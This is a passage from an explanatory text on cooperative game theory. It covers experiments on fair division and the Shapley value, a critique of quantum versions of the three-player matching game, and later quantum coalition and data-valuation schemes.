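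The demand procedure looks better on how players divided the money. Among groups that formed the grand coalition, average payoffs did not differ significantly from the Shapley values in three of the four games. I would not put much weight on this. In one of those games only 6 of 48 groups formed the grand coalition, too few to detect anything but a large difference. In the other two, the Shapley value is close to an equal split. In game 1, for instance, it gives the players about 22, 24, 24 and 30 points, while an equal split gives 25 each.

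When players made offers in turn, their average payoffs differed significantly from the Shapley values for at least three of the four players in every game. The divisions were also closer to equal than to the theoretical payoffs in every game except game 2.

Players who went first used their advantage less than the theory assumes. In Winter's procedure, they demanded roughly their Shapley value, although they should have been able to get more. Players who made offers took between a third and two thirds of the extra amount available in three of the games, and none of it in game 2.

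How groups treated the player who adds nothing also depended on the rules. When players made demands in turn, none of the 48 groups playing game 2 included player 1 in a grand coalition, and player 1 earned 0 on average, as Shapley's null-player axiom requires. When players made offers in turn, 18 of 40 groups included player 1. A proposer who needs everybody's consent has a reason to pay even a player who contributes nothing, since that player can refuse. When players could make offers freely, the others could go ahead without player 1, and only 3 of 44 groups formed the grand coalition without chat and 9 of 42 with it. Chat also made equal division more frequent.

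The stakes were again modest. Each student was paid for two of eight rounds, at 20 yen a point, so each round had a one-in-four chance of counting. In game 1, the strongest player's Shapley value exceeds an equal share by 5.4 points, or 108 yen.

### What outsiders think is fair

People who bargain may accept an equal split because it seems fair, because they fear a refusal, or because they want to finish. De Clippel and Rozen isolated fairness by using 286 judges whose fee did not depend on the division they chose. They told the judges what each coalition among three recipients could earn and asked them to divide the grand coalition's total.

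In one version the recipients had earned the coalition values by answering quiz questions, and in another they received them by chance. In both, the experimenters picked one judge's decision at random and paid the recipients accordingly. A third version described three imaginary musicians who could perform as a duo or a trio. The amounts were ten times as large, but the payments were hypothetical.

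One of the seven games was the glove market with 40 at stake instead of 1. The table lists the judges' average awards, with the musicians' amounts divided by ten.

| Division of 40 | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 13.33 | 13.33 | 13.33 |
| Judges, values earned in a quiz | 17.70 | 11.42 | 10.88 |
| Judges, values assigned by chance | 18.33 | 11.15 | 10.53 |
| Judges, musicians | 21.69 | 8.93 | 9.38 |
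| Shapley value | 26.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| Core | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The judges rewarded the player with the scarce glove, but less than the Shapley value does and far less than the core does. In the other games too, their average awards were close to a mixture of the Shapley value and equal division. The weight on the Shapley value was 0.37 both in the quiz version and when chance assigned the values, and 0.61 for the musicians. Whether the recipients had earned their positions hardly mattered, perhaps because the judges saw only the values, not the quiz.

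Feys derived the same family of mixtures by relaxing the null-player axiom, which the judges violated. When players 1 and 2 could earn 60 without player 3, and player 3 added nothing to any coalition, the judges gave player 3 an average of 11 in the quiz version and 13 in the version with chance. They came much closer to satisfying additivity, the axiom Luce and Raiffa liked least. If the trio in the glove market can earn 30 more but no pair can, an additive judge who splits the extra 30 equally should give each player 10 more. In the quiz version, player 1's average rose from 17.70 to 27.71, and the other two averages were within 0.20 of what additivity requires.

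Two of the tests of additivity failed for the musicians, and one failed when chance assigned the values. A more serious limitation is that every player in all seven games was worth 0 alone. In later experiments with about 150 online workers, some players could earn money by themselves. The awards the workers chose depended far more on these individual values than the Shapley value does, and the awards also violated additivity.

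The judges also received the coalition values in advance, as did the bargainers at Waseda and Osaka. Three real musicians would have to estimate what each duo could charge, and whoever stood to gain from a high estimate would argue for it. Announcing the values removes that dispute, along with any disagreement about what outsiders would do.

Fairness does not always determine the outcome when people bargain for themselves. In 1977 Roth and J. Keith Murnighan studied a game between a monopolist and two weaker players, much like the glove market. Chessa and colleagues report that the results, taken together across all communication and information conditions, came close to the Shapley value, despite a clear tendency towards equal splits.

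## The quantum version of the matching game

Quantum game theorists keep a game's payoffs but change the equipment that people play it with, which can change the coalition values. One of their examples is the matching game, in which the odd player out pays 1 to each of the others, so that a pair is worth 1 and a single player −1. Iqbal and Toor concluded in *Physics Letters A* in 2002 that with some quantum states, nobody has a reason to form a pair and the payoffs no longer always add up to zero. In 2018 two other authors reached the opposite conclusion on both points.

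### Quantum bits

A bit has two possible states, which the matching game labels 1 and 2. A quantum bit, or qubit, can also be in a combination of the two, called a superposition, which physicists write as

a|1⟩ + b|2⟩, where |a|² + |b|² = 1.

Here |1⟩ and |2⟩ are the basis states, and the coefficients a and b may be negative or complex. Measuring the qubit gives 1 with probability |a|² and 2 with probability |b|². It also changes the qubit. If the result is 1, the qubit is then in the state |1⟩, so a second measurement gives 1 again.

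*Studies in the Theory of Quantum Games* (Iqbal, 2004) uses a game devised by David Meyer to explain how a superposition differs from a coin that has landed out of sight. A quantum coin starts heads up. Captain Picard's opponent moves first and last, Picard moves in between, and the opponent wins if the coin ends heads up. The opponent's first move puts the coin into an equal superposition of heads and tails. Picard can flip the coin or leave it, but a flip only swaps two equal terms, so it changes nothing. The opponent repeats the first move, which turns the superposition back into heads, and wins every time. If the first move had been an ordinary coin toss, nobody could have undone it without looking.

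Three qubits have eight basis states, from |111⟩ to |222⟩. A general state gives each of them a coefficient. The weight of |211⟩, for example, is |c₂₁₁|², the probability that a measurement finds 2 for A, 1 for B and 1 for C. A state is unentangled if it is a product of separate states, one for each qubit. If each qubit is in the state (|1⟩ + |2⟩)/√2, all eight basis states have weight 1/8. The state (|111⟩ + |222⟩)/√2 is entangled because each qubit is equally likely to give 1 or 2 but all three always agree, which is impossible for a product of separate states.

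### Playing by flipping or leaving

In *A Quantum Approach To Static Games Of Complete Information* (2000), Marinatto and Weber proposed a way to play a two-player game on a quantum state. Iqbal and Toor's extension to three players works as follows.

1. An arbiter prepares a state of three qubits and sends one qubit to each player.
2. Each player either leaves their qubit alone or flips it, which turns |1⟩ into |2⟩ and |2⟩ into |1⟩. A, B and C leave theirs alone with probabilities p, q and r.
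3. The players send the qubits back. A measuring agent finds a number for each player and pays everybody what the original game pays for those three numbers.

Each player has a payoff operator, which lists the player's classical payoff for each of the eight basis states. The player's average payoff is the sum of these eight numbers, each multiplied by the probability of the corresponding result.

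If the arbiter starts with |111⟩, a player who leaves the qubit ends with 1 and a player who flips it ends with 2. Flipping or leaving is then just a way of picking a number, and the scheme gives back the classical game. A's average payoff, for example, is

−4qr − 2p + 2pq + 2pr + q + r,

which is 0 if everybody flips with probability 1/2.

Marinatto and Weber's example was a couple choosing between the opera and television, which has the same structure as the choice between the park and the café. They started from an equal superposition of "both at the opera" and "both at the television". If neither player flips, they always end up together. With the park and café payoffs, each would average 1.5, the same as when the couple tosses a single coin together. Marinatto and Weber granted that the meaning of their result was "in some sense obvious", but they regarded it as the unique solution of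 a game that classically has several.

Benjamin disagreed in *Comment on: "A quantum approach to static games of complete information"*. Both players flipping their qubits works as well as both leaving them alone, and if only one flips, their choices don't match. Players who cannot talk therefore still have to guess. Marinatto and Weber answered in their *Reply* that flipping can gain nothing and may cause a mismatch, so sensible players will leave their qubits alone.

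A flip exchanges basis states one for one and never adds two coefficients, so the trick that beat Picard, which depends on such addition, cannot occur here. The probability of each final result is the weight of the basis state it came from, whether the coefficient is positive, negative or complex. A dealer with ordinary cards could run the same game by drawing three numbers at random with the right probabilities and dealing one to each player face down. Each player then says "keep" or "switch" without looking. Marinatto and Weber observed that their quantum strategies have the same meaning as classical mixed strategies, because interference does not occur in such games.

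### A state on which nobody wants a partner

Iqbal and Toor wanted a game that treats the three players alike. They noticed that A's payoff stays the same when B and C exchange moves if the starting state contains only |111⟩, |222⟩, |211⟩ and |122⟩. Let w be the total weight on |111⟩ and |222⟩, and u the total weight on |211⟩ and |122⟩, so that w + u = 1. They then used A's payoff formula for all three players and worked out what a pair can secure by tossing one coin to decide whether both flip or both leave:

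- a pair is worth w − u,
- a single player is worth −(w + u) = −1.

For |111⟩ these are the classical values, 1 and −1. If u is greater than w, the pair's value is negative. The case that interested Iqbal and Toor most was the state

c₂₁₁|211⟩ + c₁₂₂|122⟩,

in which u is 1. The pair and the single player are then both worth −1, and they concluded that the players have no motivation to form a coalition. On this state, the three payoffs add up to

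8(p + q + r − pq − qr − rp) − 6,

which is zero only when p + q + r − pq − qr − rp = 3/4. That is the case if everybody flips with probability 1/2. If nobody flips, the total is −6. Iqbal and Toor called this the essential difference between the two forms of the game, since the classical game is always zero-sum.

The conclusion about coalitions does not follow even from these numbers. Alone, B and C are worth −1 each, or −2 in total. Together they are worth −1, so they would still gain 1 by joining. Iqbal and Toor compared the pair's value with one player's value, but the test for superadditivity is whether it is at least the sum of both players' values.

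### Where the missing money went

The published payoffs are enough to check the numbers. The following calculation uses those payoffs and does not appear in either of the disputing papers.

The classical payoffs add up to 0 whatever numbers the players pick, and a measurement always gives one number for each player. The quantum game is therefore zero-sum for every starting state and every choice of moves.

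Iqbal and Toor got a different total because they applied A's formula to B and C. That would be right if the starting state were symmetric across the players, but in |211⟩ A's number differs from the other two. For this state, the table compares what the measuring agent would pay with what the formula gives.

| Who flips | Numbers found | Payoffs of A, B, C | Formula applied to A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
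| Nobody | 2, 1, 1 | −2, 1, 1 | −2, −2, −2 |
| Only A | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
| Only B | 2, 2, 1 | 1, 1, −2 | 1, 0, 1 |
| Only C | 2, 1, 2 | 1, −2, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |

The formula is correct for A in every row. But if nobody flips, it makes B and C lose 2 each, although A is the odd one and pays each of them 1. All three players would then lose 2, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. The calculation needs A's payoff to stay the same when B and C trade moves, which it does, but it also needs A and B to be interchangeable, which they are not on this state.

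Elgazzar and Elrayes (2018), in *Quantum Symmetric Cooperative Game with a Harmonious Coalition*, gave B and C their own payoffs and required partners to make the same move, which is what they mean by "harmonious". The three players' payoffs always add up to zero. B and C are worth 1 together and A is worth −1, whatever the weights of the four basis states, so the players do have a reason to join.

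These values for B and C and for A are correct, but Elgazzar and Elrayes explain the disagreement incorrectly. They attribute it to their starting state and to the idea of a harmonious coalition. But Iqbal and Toor used the same four basis states, and their pair also made matching moves based on a single coin toss. The two calculations differ only in the payoffs they assign to B and C.

The claim that all three pairs are worth 1 is also weaker than it looks, because the three values come from three different games. For A and B, Elgazzar and Elrayes switch to a starting state in which the qubits of A and B always agree, and they make the corresponding change for A and C. A characteristic function has to list what each coalition could secure in a single game, and an arbiter who prepares the state before the players choose partners cannot suit it to every pair.

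### What each pair is worth on a fixed state

If everyone uses the same starting state, a short argument gives the value of any pair. Let m be the probability that measuring the starting state would give both partners the same number.

Suppose the partners make the same move and toss one coin to decide whether both leave or both flip. Their numbers then match with probability m. When they match, the coin makes their common number equally likely to agree or disagree with the third player's, whatever the third player does. As in the classical game, a match therefore wins them 1 on average and a mismatch loses them 1. Their average payoff is m − (1 − m) = 2m − 1.

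The partners can also arrange for exactly one of them to flip, and let the coin decide which. Matches then become mismatches and the average is 1 − 2m. The third player can hold the pair to these averages by flipping with probability 1/2. So

v(pair) = |2m − 1|,

and the third player is worth the negative of that.

On Iqbal and Toor's four basis states, the qubits of B and C always agree, so m = 1 and v(BC) = 1. Those of A and B agree on |111⟩ and |222⟩ and disagree on |211⟩ and |122⟩, so m = w. Since w + u = 1, it follows that

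v(AB) = v(AC) = |w − u|.

The next table applies the rule to several starting states.

| Basis states and their weights | B and C | A and B, or A and C | A alone | B or C alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 only | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 211 and 122, in any proportion | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Half on 111 and 222, half on 211 and 122 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 211, 121 and 112, a third each | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
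| All eight, an eighth each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row shows the state for which Iqbal and Toor thought the motive to join had disappeared. Its coalition values are the same as in the classical game, because starting from |211⟩ only swaps the meanings of A's two moves, so A now picks 2 by leaving the qubit alone. Frąckiewicz (2013) makes the same point about two-player games in *A comment on the generalization of the Marinatto-Weber quantum game scheme*, where starting from a different basis state only reorders the rows or columns of the payoff table. A and B can still win 1 between them if exactly one of them flips. If they had to make the same move, as Elgazzar and Elrayes require, they would average −1.

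In the third row the players' positions do differ. An unentangled state gives these values, with A's qubit in an equal superposition and the other two in |1⟩. Flipping A's qubit changes nothing, so A in effect always tosses a coin. B and C can match each other for certain without tossing a coin themselves, and so win 1 from A on average. The Shapley value is −2/3 for A and 1/3 for each of the others, although the rules favour nobody.

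Frąckiewicz (2014), in *A new model for quantum games based on the Marinatto-Weber approach*, lists this as a flaw in the scheme. In his two-player example, the payoffs are 5 and 3 if both players make their first choice, 3 and 5 if both make their second, and 1 each otherwise. The starting state is unentangled, with player 2's qubit in an equal superposition, so player 2's choice has no effect on the payoffs. Player 1 leaves the first qubit alone, and the players average 3 and 2 respectively. Basis states reproduce the classical game, but unentangled states in general do not, contrary to Iqbal and Toor's description of the scheme.

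The state in the fourth row treats all three players alike, and the pairs are still worth less than in the classical game. With equal coefficients, this state is a W state, a standard example of entanglement. Two partners' numbers start out matching only a third of the time, so the partners do best if exactly one of them flips. Since |2m − 1| is never more than 1, no starting state can make a pair worth more than in the classical game. Some states make it worth less, which helps the player left out.

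The game in the last row comes from an unentangled state with every qubit in an equal superposition, and coalitions really are pointless in it. No player can change anything by flipping, and every player averages 0.

Some other states give the same values, but in all of them the players' choices have no effect on their average payoffs. All three pairs are worth 0 only if each pair's numbers match half the time. That requires four cases to be equally likely: nobody is odd, A is odd, B is odd, or C is odd. Flips only rearrange these cases, so each keeps its probability of 1/4. The advantage of joining therefore disappears completely only when the players' choices don't matter.

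### The version of 2023

Iqbal, Chappell and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving game theoretical dilemmas with quantum states*, returned to the matching game with a different construction. The players no longer flip qubits. Each player's two choices become the two possible results, +1 and −1, of a measurement. Each payoff depends on the probabilities P(a), P(b) and P(c) that a given player's result is +1, and on the probabilities P(ab), P(ac) and P(bc) that two given players' results both are. For A the payoff is

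2[P(ab) + P(ac) − 2P(bc) − P(a)] + P(b) + P(c).

B and C have corresponding formulas. The three always add up to zero, so the game is zero-sum, unlike the 2002 version.

Iqbal and colleagues then calculate the probabilities from a quantum state. They hope to find combinations of probabilities that no ordinary random process could produce, which can be tested with inequalities from a theorem by the philosopher Arthur Fine. For the matching game, they describe a family of states in which the three players have equal probabilities and each player's payoff is 0. They conclude that the players have no motivation to form a coalition.

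Payoffs of 0 are not enough to show that two players have no reason to form a pair. In the classical game the players also average 0 if each tosses a coin, yet any two can gain by cooperating. We would also have to know what a pair could achieve by changing its moves, and here a pair has no moves to change because the state fixes all the probabilities. The family even includes the state in which all three results are certain to be +1. Under the flip-or-leave scheme, that state reproduces the classical game, in which every pair is worth 1.

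Iqbal and colleagues also make a mistake in calculating the probabilities. They compute P(ab) as the probability that A and B get the same result, but Fine's theorem and the payoff formula require the probability that both get +1. Suppose that A and B are certain to get −1 and C is certain to get +1. C is the odd one, so the payoffs should be 1, 1 and −2, but their formulas give 3, 3 and −6. For the entangled state in which all three always agree, they obtain P(a) = 1/2 and P(ab) = 1, but A and B cannot both get +1 more often than A does. This mistake produces the violation of the inequalities that they report for this state. They use only one kind of measurement on each qubit, so the weights of the eight basis states always form an ordinary joint distribution, and no violation is possible.

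### The old game or a new one?

Even with correct payoffs, a critic can question whether the third, fourth and last rows of the table describe the matching game at all. In *Classical Rules in Quantum Games* (2002), the Bell Labs physicists van Enk and Pike raised this objection to a quantum version of the Prisoner's Dilemma by Jens Eisert, Martin Wilkens and Maciej Lewenstein. In the original, two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The quantum version adds moves, including one called Q.

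| | Bob: C | Bob: D | Bob: Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice: C** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 1, 1 |
| **Alice: D** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 5 |
| **Alice: Q** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

If both play Q, each gets 3 and neither gains by switching to another move in the table, so the dilemma seems to disappear. Van Enk and Pike replied that anybody could print this table and play the game without quantum equipment. They argued that playing Q solves a game with three moves, not the original game with two, because "if you change the rules, you change the game". They contrasted this with Shor's quantum algorithm, which solves the same problem of factoring large numbers that classical computers find hard.

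They also pointed out that an entangled state gives players correlated random choices, which non-cooperative games forbid. This explains why Marinatto and Weber's couple did so well. Correlation is no advantage in a cooperative game, because partners may share a coin anyway. In the matching game, the arbiter's state adds a source of randomness that the players do not control, like the dealer with the face-down cards.

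Iqbal and Toor anticipated part of this objection. They assumed that because the arbiter could send the state that reproduces the classical game, every other state gives a quantum form of the same game. Iqbal later defended the approach by arguing that a quantum form need only contain the classical game as a special case. This requirement is very weak, since even a dealer who replaces the players' picks with random numbers meets it, as long as the dealer could have chosen to keep the picks. If we accept it, we can call the last row a form of the matching game, but then a change in coalition values is due to the dealer rather than to any effect of quantum mechanics on cooperation.

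N. Vyas and Colin Benjamin (a different Benjamin from the one who commented on Marinatto and Weber) attempted a more direct refutation in 2017. They let players flip or leave the qubits of an entangled state and obtained a payoff of 2.5 each in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which they thought no classical version could match. Groisman (2018), in *When quantum games can be played classically*, found that their payoff table combines results from two different starting states and two different measuring procedures. The payoff of 2.5 also requires one player to flip and the other not to, so the two would have to agree in advance who does what. With the same state and procedure throughout, the ordinary moves also produce 2.5. Groisman concluded that new strategies define a new game, and that an ordinary payoff table can represent it.

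A more promising defence is to treat the starting state as the players' joint strategy rather than as part of the rules. Marinatto and Weber called the state a strategy and the flips mere tactics. But Frąckiewicz objected that players choose their strategies, whereas here the arbiter chooses the state. He therefore proposed that each of the two players also announce "classical" or "quantum". They use the arbiter's state only if both say "quantum", and otherwise they play on the basis state that reproduces the original game.

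We can extend his rule to the matching game by letting any one of the three players insist on |111⟩. Two partners can then say "classical", toss one coin and average 1, whatever the third player does. The third player can say "classical", flip with probability 1/2 and average at least −1. Since the game is zero-sum, neither side can guarantee more. Every coalition value is therefore the same as in the classical game, whatever state the arbiter prepares.

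Giving the players more freedom with their own qubits has the same effect. Benjamin called it a severe restriction that players may only flip their qubits or leave them alone, and noted that a player who may also measure can destroy the entanglement and then flip the qubit if desired. In the matching game, such a player can set the qubit to any chosen number, so both sides recover their classical guarantees and all eight values again return to what they were. Marinatto and Weber had chosen the smallest set of moves that reproduces the classical results, and were willing to enlarge it as long as it still reproduced them. The arbiter's state affects the coalition values in this game only while the players have to accept it and may not measure their own qubits.

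Van Enk and Pike recommended quantum games that exploit the correlations between separated qubits, which play no role when the players send everything back to one place for measurement. Iqbal describes an example by Lev Vaidman in which three partners go to distant places and each answers one of two questions, X or Y, with +1 or −1. Either all three get question X, or one gets X and the others get Y. They win if the product of their answers is −1 in the first case and +1 in the second.

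If the partners fix all their answers in advance, they cannot win on all four possible sets of questions. To do so, the four products of their answers would have to multiply to −1, but each partner's answer to each question appears in exactly two of the products, so the products multiply to +1. If the four sets are equally likely, the partners therefore win at most 3/4 of the time. Sharing a coin does not help, because they can only use it to choose among such plans. If they instead share three entangled qubits and each measures one of them in one of two ways, depending on the question, they always win. Entanglement therefore increases what the coalition can guarantee under the same questions and winning conditions.

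## Entangled choices and shared quantum data: two later quantum coalition games

In the matching game, a quantum state affected the numbers the players ended up with, and the coalition values had to be worked out from those numbers. Two later proposals use quantum states differently. Eryganov, Hrdina and Návrat (2023), in *Quantization of two- and three-player cooperative games based on QRA*, keep an ordinary list of coalition values and use quantum bits to determine which players join. QRA, or quantum register algebra, is the notation they use for their calculations. Qian and Qian (2026), in *Shapley Valuation of Finite-Copy Quantum Data Depends on Physical Access*, derive the coalition values themselves from quantum data.

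### A qubit that records who joins

In the scheme of Eryganov and colleagues each player has one qubit, where |1⟩ means that the player is in the coalition and |0⟩ that the player is out. A basis state therefore names a coalition. With two players, |10⟩ is player 1 alone and |11⟩ is the grand coalition. A final measurement picks one basis state, and that coalition forms. Its members divide its value according to the Shapley value of the game among themselves, and everybody else gets nothing. A player's average payoff, which they call the quantum Shapley value, is

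the sum, over all coalitions S that contain the player, of P(S) × the player's Shapley value within S,

where P(S) is the probability that the measurement picks S. The characteristic function stays as it was. The new ingredient is the list of probabilities.

Eryganov and colleagues call this the first attempt to quantise cooperative games, although Iqbal and Toor had applied the Marinatto–Weber scheme to the matching game in 2002. However, Iqbal and Toor quantised the strategic game from which coalition values come, so the two approaches start at different points.

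Entanglement enters before the players do anything. Both qubits start in |00⟩, and an entangling operation of strength γ turns this into

cos(γ/2)|00⟩ + i sin(γ/2)|11⟩,

where i is the square root of −1. At γ = 0 nothing happens. At γ = π/2, the largest strength allowed, the two basis states have weight 1/2 each, so the players are either both in or both out. Eryganov and colleagues interpret γ as the strength of an agreement made beforehand. Each player then rotates their own qubit by an angle between 0 and π/2, which expresses how much they want to change the starting position. An angle of 0 leaves the qubit alone and an angle of π/2 flips it.

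### Where the 64 per cent comes from

Their smallest example is a vote in which two players have one vote each and one vote is enough to win. Here v(1) = v(2) = v(12) = 1, so v(1) + v(2) is greater than v(12), and the game is neither superadditive nor constant-sum. The Shapley value gives each player 1/2.

Now let γ = π/4, and suppose that player 1 flips the qubit while player 2 rotates by π/4.

| Coalition that forms | Probability | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
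|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.073 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 1 alone | 0.427 | 1 | 0 |
| Player 2 alone | 0.073 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0.427 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| **Average** | | 0.640 | 0.287 |

Player 1 gets 64% of the prize instead of 50%, Player 2 gets 29%, and nobody gets the remaining 7%. The payoffs add up to the average value of the coalition that forms, so they can fall short of v(N), which violates the efficiency axiom.

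Player 1 gains because player 2 hesitates, not because of entanglement. With γ = 0, player 1 always joins, player 2 joins half the time, and player 1 averages 75%, compared with 37.5% at full entanglement. Player 2 has no reason to hesitate, since player 2 would get 43% instead of 29% by flipping the qubit. In this example each player does better by flipping, whatever the other does, but if both flip, each gets 43%, less than the Shapley value.

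The scheme also leaves out the most natural outcome of this game. Each player can win alone, so the two would do best to stay apart and earn 1 each, but no basis state describes two separate coalitions. In |10⟩, player 2 gets nothing despite being worth 1 alone.

### Two coins would do

The two-player version needs no quantum equipment. The amplitude of |11⟩ after the rotations, for angles θ₁ and θ₂, is

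cos(γ/2) sin θ₁ sin θ₂ + i sin(γ/2) cos θ₁ cos θ₂.

One term is real and the other imaginary, so they never cancel or reinforce each other, and the squared magnitude of their sum is the sum of their squared magnitudes. The same is true of the other three basis states. A dealer could therefore get the same probabilities by putting both players in with probability sin²(γ/2) and otherwise leaving both out, after which each player switches with probability sin²θ.

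Eryganov and colleagues find that a prior agreement can only hurt players who would gain by merging, and this is true in their model. When two players gain by merging, each one's Shapley value is more than that player is worth alone. The quantum value is an average of those two numbers and 0, so it cannot exceed the Shapley value unless the Shapley value is negative. However, the model's "full agreement" brings the players together only half the time. Raising γ to π would bring them together for certain, which is closer to what people mean by an agreement, but the model does not allow γ to go that high.

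Their three-player example gives the players 1, 2 and 1 votes and requires 2 to win. Player 2 can win alone, and players 1 and 3 can win together. This is the dual of the glove market, with player 2 in the position of the left glove's owner, so the Shapley value is again 2/3 for that player and 1/6 for each of the others. If player 2 stays out and players 1 and 3 join without entanglement, they get 1/2 each, as they would in any account of the game without player 2.

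With three players the amplitudes can cancel. One option in the scheme prepares the state (|000⟩ + |111⟩)/√2, with real coefficients. If all three players then rotate by π/4, the two terms cancel for every coalition with an odd number of members. The measurement gives the empty coalition or one of the three pairs, each with probability 1/4, whereas three independent coins would give each of the eight coalitions probability 1/8. In the voting example, player 2 gets an average payoff of 1/2 and the others get 1/8 each. But the payoffs depend only on which coalition forms, so a dealer who knew these probabilities could produce the same average payoffs by drawing the coalition at random.

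### Data that a measurement uses up

Qian and Qian instead study how to divide the credit for a result among the people who supplied the data. This is a familiar use of the Shapley value with ordinary data, because anyone can copy a record and read it as often as they like. An unknown quantum state cannot be copied, and it cannot be read repeatedly in the same way because a measurement generally changes it. What the learner finds out also depends on which measurements they can carry out.

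They define the value of a coalition S as

v(S) = the lowest expected error without any data − the lowest expected error with the data of S.

Both minimums are taken over the access model, which is the set of all procedures that the learner's equipment allows. The states and the task stay fixed while the access model changes.

The worked example has a hidden class, 0, 1 or 2, each with probability 1/3, which determines which of three rules for labelling inputs is right. The learner has to pick one. Any two rules disagree on two of the three possible inputs, so the error is 2/3 if the learner picks a wrong rule and zero otherwise. Without data the learner guesses wrong two times in three, for an expected error of 4/9. If p is the best probability of identifying the class from coalition S's data, then v(S) = ⅔(p − ⅓).

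Contributor A supplies an ordinary record that reveals the class with probability 37/40 and is otherwise blank. When the record is blank, the learner guesses, so p = 0.95.

Contributor B supplies two qubits, both in the same one of three states:

- |0⟩ for class 0,
- −½|0⟩ + (√3/2)|1⟩ for class 1,
- −½|0⟩ − (√3/2)|1⟩ for class 2.

No measurement can tell these three states apart with certainty. Suppose the learner has to measure the qubits one after the other, though the choice of the second measurement may depend on the first result. (Physicists call this one-way LOCC, for local operations and classical communication.) A suitable first measurement rules out one class and leaves the other two equally likely. The second then distinguishes the two remaining states, whose overlap is 1/2, with probability

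½(1 + √(1 − ¼)) = ½ + √3/4 ≈ 0.933,

which is the best that this kind of access allows. A learner who can measure both qubits together does better. The overlap between two of the *pairs* is only 1/4, so the three possible pairs are close to perfectly distinguishable, and the best joint measurement succeeds with probability ½ + √2/3 ≈ 0.971. B's qubits are not entangled with each other. The advantage comes entirely from the joint measurement.

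If both contributors take part, the learner reads A's record first and turns to B's qubits only if it is blank.

| | Qubits measured one after the other | Qubits measured together |
|---|---|---|
| v(A) | 0.411 | 0.411 |
| v(B) | 0.400 | 0.425 |
| v(AB) | 0.441 | 0.443 |
| Shapley value of A | 0.226 | 0.214 |
| Shapley value of B | 0.215 | 0.229 |

A ranks first in the left column and B in the right, although each supplies the same thing in both. A's share falls because A adds less when it arrives after B, 0.018 in the right column compared with 0.041 in the left.

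With two players, the difference between the Shapley values always equals the difference between what the players are worth alone, so the ranking reverses exactly when better equipment lifts B's value past A's. This also explains a theorem that Qian and Qian prove for any case in which one access model includes everything the other allows. If the better equipment raises B's value by some amount, one can construct an ordinary record for a rival contributor whose value lies midway between B's two values. The rival then leads B by half that amount under the poorer equipment and trails by half of it under the better. No ordinary record can make the smaller of the two gaps any larger. In the example, B's value rises by 0.0256, so the smaller gap can be at most 0.0128. With 37/40, the gaps are 0.0113 and 0.0143.

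A second theorem covers any number of contributors and pairs of access models where neither model includes the other. It gives the most that a change of equipment can alter any one share or the gap between any two shares.

### Two contributors who know the same thing

These coalition values are far from superadditive. A and B are worth 0.411 and 0.400 separately, a total of 0.811, but their coalition is worth only 0.441. Both supply information about the same hidden class, and once the learner knows the class, more data adds nothing. No data set can be worth more than 4/9 ≈ 0.444.

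The calculation assigns credit after the fact, and nobody in this game decides whether to join. If this were a bargain, A would refuse to join, because A is worth 0.411 alone and its Shapley value is only 0.226. The core is empty for the same reason. The sum of 0.811 would make sense only if two separate learners each used one contributor's data on a task of their own.

The game also has no opponent. When a contributor is missing, the learner has less data, but the missing contributor neither gains from this nor tries to cause it. So the question on which Iqbal and Toor disagreed with Elgazzar and Elrayes, whether a quantum version stays zero-sum, does not arise. The characteristic function is not constant-sum either, because v(A) + v(B) is nearly twice v(AB).

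Part of the oddity comes from leaving the learner out. If the learner is a third player, without whom the data are worth nothing, the game is superadditive and resembles the glove market, with the learner holding the scarce glove. When the qubits must be measured in turn, the Shapley values are 0.282 for the learner, 0.082 for A and 0.077 for B. With joint measurements, A gets 0.074 and B gets 0.082, so their ranking still reverses.

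### Is the reversal a curiosity?

Qian and Qian chose the number 37/40 to make the example work, so they also tested randomly generated data. Four contributors each supplied one qubit whose state depended on a hidden class. One learner could measure the qubits only separately, along standard directions, while the other could measure them all together. When the states behaved like ordinary records, the two learners did equally well and no ranking changed. As the states became more quantum, pairs of contributors swapped places more often. When the states were most quantum, at least one pair swapped places in about two thirds of the data sets.

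They then made small random changes to 65 of the data sets that had reversals. At the largest disturbance, 81% of the trials still showed some reversal, and 64% showed the original pair swapping. The reversals that disappeared were mostly near ties.

In a third test, ten contributors supplied training examples for a small quantum neural network. Allowing one extra kind of joint operation in the network changed the contributors' ranking in all ten data sets, and about 18% of pairs swapped places. A contributor's share typically changed by about 0.003. This is small, since the ten contributors divide a total of at most 0.5, but it is about nine times the change from starting training at different initial settings.

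Van Enk and Pike's objection that new rules make a new game has little force here, because Qian and Qian agree that each access model gives its own coalition values. They claim that a quantum state has no value apart from the equipment used to read it. Unlike the voting example, this one also has a feature that a dealer with coins cannot imitate, because the learner who measures the qubits together gets information that the other learner cannot.

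If the learner always uses the same training procedure, whether or not it is the best one, each contributor's Shapley value is simply the average result of a single measurement on the whole set of data. Estimating that value still uses up fresh copies of the data, and halving the error takes about four times as many copies.

### A coalition list written as a quantum state

Katar (2026), in *Cut Rank of Coalitional Value Tensors Counts Cross-Cut Harsanyi Interactions*, connects the two subjects in a third way, by using the 2ⁿ coalition values of an n-player game as the coefficients of an n-qubit state, after scaling them so that their squares add up to 1. Eryganov and colleagues also match basis states with coalitions, but their coefficients determine how likely a coalition is to form, while Katar's are the scaled coalition values. Katar uses only the vocabulary of quantum physics, and notes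 that "no physical system is involved".

The glove market, in which only player 1 has a left glove, becomes

(|110⟩ + |101⟩ + |111⟩)/√3.

The game that assigns 1 to each single player and 0 to every other coalition gives the W state from the previous section. Any game in which a coalition is worth the sum of its members' individual values, all non-zero, becomes a W state after a suitable reversible operation on each qubit. If each member instead multiplies the coalition's stake by some factor other than 1, and the coalition is worth the profit, the game becomes (|00…0⟩ + |11…1⟩)/√2 after operations of the same kind.

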